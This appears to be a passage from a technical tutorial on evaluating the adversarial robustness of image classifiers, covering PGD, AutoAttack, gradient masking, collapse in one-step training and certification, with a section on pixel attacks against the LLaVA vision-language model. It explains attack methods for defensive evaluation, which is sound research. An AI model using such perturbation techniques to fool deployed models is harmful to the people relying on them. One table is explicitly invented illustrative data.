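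Wang, Xie and colleagues measured how well LLaVA, a model that connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, resists attacks on the image that accompanies a question. During tuning, the attack changed the pixels to make the model predict the wrong next word, and the model learned to produce the right answer anyway. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images.

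| Training of LLaVA | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning, robust image encoder | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| PGD-3 tuning at 4/255, robust image encoder | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| PGD-5 tuning at 8/255, robust image encoder | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness came from the image encoder, since LLaVA with OpenAI's ordinary CLIP encoder scored 0.3% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Adversarial tuning added at most 11 points and somewhat lowered clean accuracy. The longer attack also allowed larger perturbations, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the two extra steps. Five-step tuning took only about a day and a half on 32 graphics cards, partly because it trained only a small set of weights added to the language model. But tuning could not replace robust pre-training. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it with an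 ordinary CLIP encoder, the model broke down completely.

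## Testing a network trained with one-step examples

A network can do well in one-step training either by becoming robust or by making FGSM miss the damaging changes, so testing it with FGSM cannot show which has happened. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn against testing only with the training attack, even if it is the strongest known, because training has tuned the network against it. They also point out that FGSM was designed to demonstrate that networks are nearly linear, not to measure robustness.

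### An impossible score

Shaham and colleagues tested only with one-step attacks. The 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 that Mądry and colleagues objected to shows how misleading such a test can be. At that ε, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The network must give that square a single label, which is correct for only about a tenth of a ten-class test set. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 10%, and the one-step attack overestimated it by some 60 percentage points.

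FGSM cannot produce the grey square from a black-and-white digit. At ε = 0.7, it moves a black pixel (0) to 0.7 or, after clipping, leaves it at 0, and it moves a white pixel (1) to 0.3 or leaves it at 1. An attack with shorter steps can stop at the grey value, 0.5.

The objection assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Shaham and colleagues pre-processed their CIFAR-10 images, so their budget of 0.7 may have been on a different scale.

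### PGD with enough steps and restarts

The first serious test is PGD from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Restarts helped the attack more than extra steps did here. The network should count as robust on an image only if it classifies that image correctly in every run. If one attack succeeds on half the images and a second succeeds on the other half, the network's accuracy is 50% against each attack, but it is not robust on any image.

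The number of attack steps needed varies. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling it and checking that accuracy does not fall further, then trying other step sizes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on how long the attack took to converge. For a network trained with one-step examples on CIFAR-10, the 50 steps and ten restarts that Wong and colleagues used are a reasonable start. Three steps are too few, since a collapsed network can look robust to them.

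### AutoAttack's four attacks

A PGD test still depends on the tester's choice of step size and loss. AutoAttack sets these in advance. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. At set points during its 100 iterations, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled. After each halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

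The second attack is APGD with a different loss. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by using the class scores z:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the network far more confident but leaves this loss at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one wrong class at a time and tries the nine with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

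The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake and succeeds if that change is within the budget. It also tries nine wrong classes. FAB uses gradients of the scores, so it avoids some but not all failures of the loss gradient.

Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the network's output scores show that it is closer to a mistake. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. Misleading gradients can make the other three attacks all fail, but they don't affect Square Attack. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and all four together reduced it to 18.5%.

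Croce and Hein also tested the random-start networks of Wong and colleagues:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 98.5% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 45.9% | 86.7% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 43.2% | 86.3% |
| FAB, targeted | 43.7% | 88.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| All four | 43.2% | 82.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack without gradients is the weakest, as one would expect if the network's gradients are useful. On MNIST, it is the strongest by three points, which suggests mild gradient masking. Wong and colleagues' exact checks on MNIST do not contradict this, because they covered smaller networks and a budget of only 0.1. One-step training is not the only cause, since Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks by two points on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

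For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. AutoAttack can also change how methods rank, as in the benchmark by Pan and Yao, where LIET is more accurate than PGD training with weight averaging under a 50-step attack but less accurate under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, so a network that passes it may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack designed for that network.

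### Transferred examples, larger budgets and new seeds

The next test uses adversarial examples made for another network. This source network should be as similar as possible to the target, because a poor source makes almost any network look robust. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate on PGD-7 examples made with its own gradient. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD-7 examples from an independently trained copy and 86.0% on those from an ordinarily trained copy, close to its clean accuracy of 87.3%.

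Transferred examples should do less damage than a direct attack, as they did here. If they do more, the direct attack is failing to find some harmful changes to the input. If a one-step run may have collapsed, a checkpoint from before the suspected collapse can be used to generate transferred examples with little extra compute.

The tester should then raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy rises or levels off above zero, the attack is failing. The tester should also try smaller budgets, because a collapsed network may resist a full-length FGSM step but fail against a shorter one.

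Finally, the whole training run needs repeating with new random seeds, because collapse can depend on chance. If a method collapses in a fraction r of runs, four runs all survive with probability (1 − r)⁴. This is still 5% when r is 0.53, so the four successful runs reported by Pan are consistent with a collapse rate that high. Ruling out a rate above 10% by the same 5% criterion would take 29 runs without a collapse, and ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59. Few groups train that many networks, so a claim that a method "prevents" collapse is usually based on only three or four runs.

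### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six completely and one partly. PGD training was one of the two exceptions. They list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks. A longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably become stuck.
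- Attacks without access to the network's gradient do better than attacks with full access.
- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random changes per image.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The first sign, a one-step attack outperforming a multi-step one, is easy to misread after one-step training. A collapsed network can have over 80% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD-10. The multi-step attack then does better, as it should, even though the gradient at the clean image is useless. The sign appears only if the multi-step attack is too weak to escape the region where the gradient is misleading.

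Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and, according to its developers, shows none of the five signs. They trained it with Wong and colleagues' one-step method on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255. Adding noise to the weights raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.9% to 60.6%. But each gradient then depended on a random draw, and when the attack averaged 25 gradients at every step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the network was less robust with the noise than without it.

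*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack. The tester uses the original classifier to build a two-class problem in which adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak, and its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness. Success shows only that the attack can work on a related problem.

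The most demanding approach is to design an attack for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does this for thirteen defences, using each one's paper and source code to look for weak points. An obvious candidate weak point in plain FGSM training is that it always computes the attack gradient at the clean image, so an adaptive attack should also start from points well away from that image.

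### What to monitor during training

These tests are too slow to run throughout training, but faster measurements can catch most collapses. One is accuracy under PGD-10 on images held out of training. Another is the cosine between the training attack's perturbation and a multi-step one. A falling cosine gives early warning of a collapse, but in Pan's runs the decline took less than an epoch, so logging once per epoch would miss most of it. Running PGD-10 on one batch in every 50 adds ten attack passes to every 100 full passes of one-step training, an overhead of about 10%.

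The third measurement is how far the loss at a changed image differs from its linear prediction, J(x) + g·δ.

In plain FGSM training, computing the error at the FGSM image takes almost no extra computation, because training already runs the network on both the clean image and the FGSM image. The error at the PGD image is more informative and can be computed by reusing the perturbation from the second measurement. Either error is a lower bound on γ, the largest error anywhere in the ball.

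The following two invented log entries show averages over held-out CIFAR-10 images for a network trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255.

| Invented log entry | Healthy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78% | 86% |
| FGSM accuracy | 52% | 84% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 47% | 1% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD-10 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Clean loss | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| FGSM loss, linear prediction | 1.33 | 1.39 |
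| FGSM loss, measured | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| PGD-10 loss, linear prediction | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| PGD-10 loss, measured | 1.45 | 6.00 |

Someone tracking only clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy and FGSM loss would think the collapsed network had improved. In the healthy network, the linear prediction of the loss is off by 0.03 at the FGSM image and 0.17 at the PGD image. In the collapsed network, the FGSM step raises the loss by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.94, and the prediction at the PGD image is 5.5 too low. The right response to a collapse is to stop training and return to earlier weights that are still robust.

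Pan saw gaps of 15 points between FGSM and PGD accuracy in healthy runs, so a moderate gap is not a reliable warning of collapse. Monitoring can also affect which runs collapse. Adding measurements between batches altered Pan's sequence of random numbers, so different seeds collapsed. Giving the monitoring code its own random number generator should avoid this.

### Choosing the epoch and the data

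Keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 validation accuracy can hide a late collapse, so a report should also give the final epoch's accuracy. The cosine can help reject checkpoints that only appear robust. One of Pan's selected checkpoints had 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its cosine was 0.055, so multiplying the selection score by the cosine would have rejected it.

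The cosine does not detect every failure. It was still high, at 0.854, in the run where Pan's network lost its robustness on test images but not on validation images. Pan's explanation is that the network had memorised the validation images, which is puzzling because those images were held out of training. Whatever the cause, the final test needs images that played no part in training or selection.

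Even a separate test set can overstate a network's robustness on new images if the synthetic training images resemble the test images. Pan and Yao ban outside and generated data, which makes their comparison of training methods fairer but doesn't show how robust the best network trained on generated data would be on new images.

### Measured and certified robustness

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no allowed change can alter the prediction for a particular image.

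For some networks, the upper limit on robust accuracy found by attacks is close to the lower limit established by proof. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose developers had trained it to be easy to certify. At ε = 0.3, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The difference is 64 of the 10,000 test images, which were neither successfully attacked nor proven robust.

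The one-step CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have no comparable lower limit. If such a network keeps 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, its true robust accuracy might be lower, and no proof limits how much lower, because exact checks are too slow for networks of this size and layer-by-layer bounds are too loose. Training a network to be certifiable makes proofs easier, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defences usually appeared far more robust.

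A certificate covers only the checked images and changes within the stated ball. It does not guarantee the prediction on a new image, or on a checked image after a small rotation that changes many pixels by more than ε.
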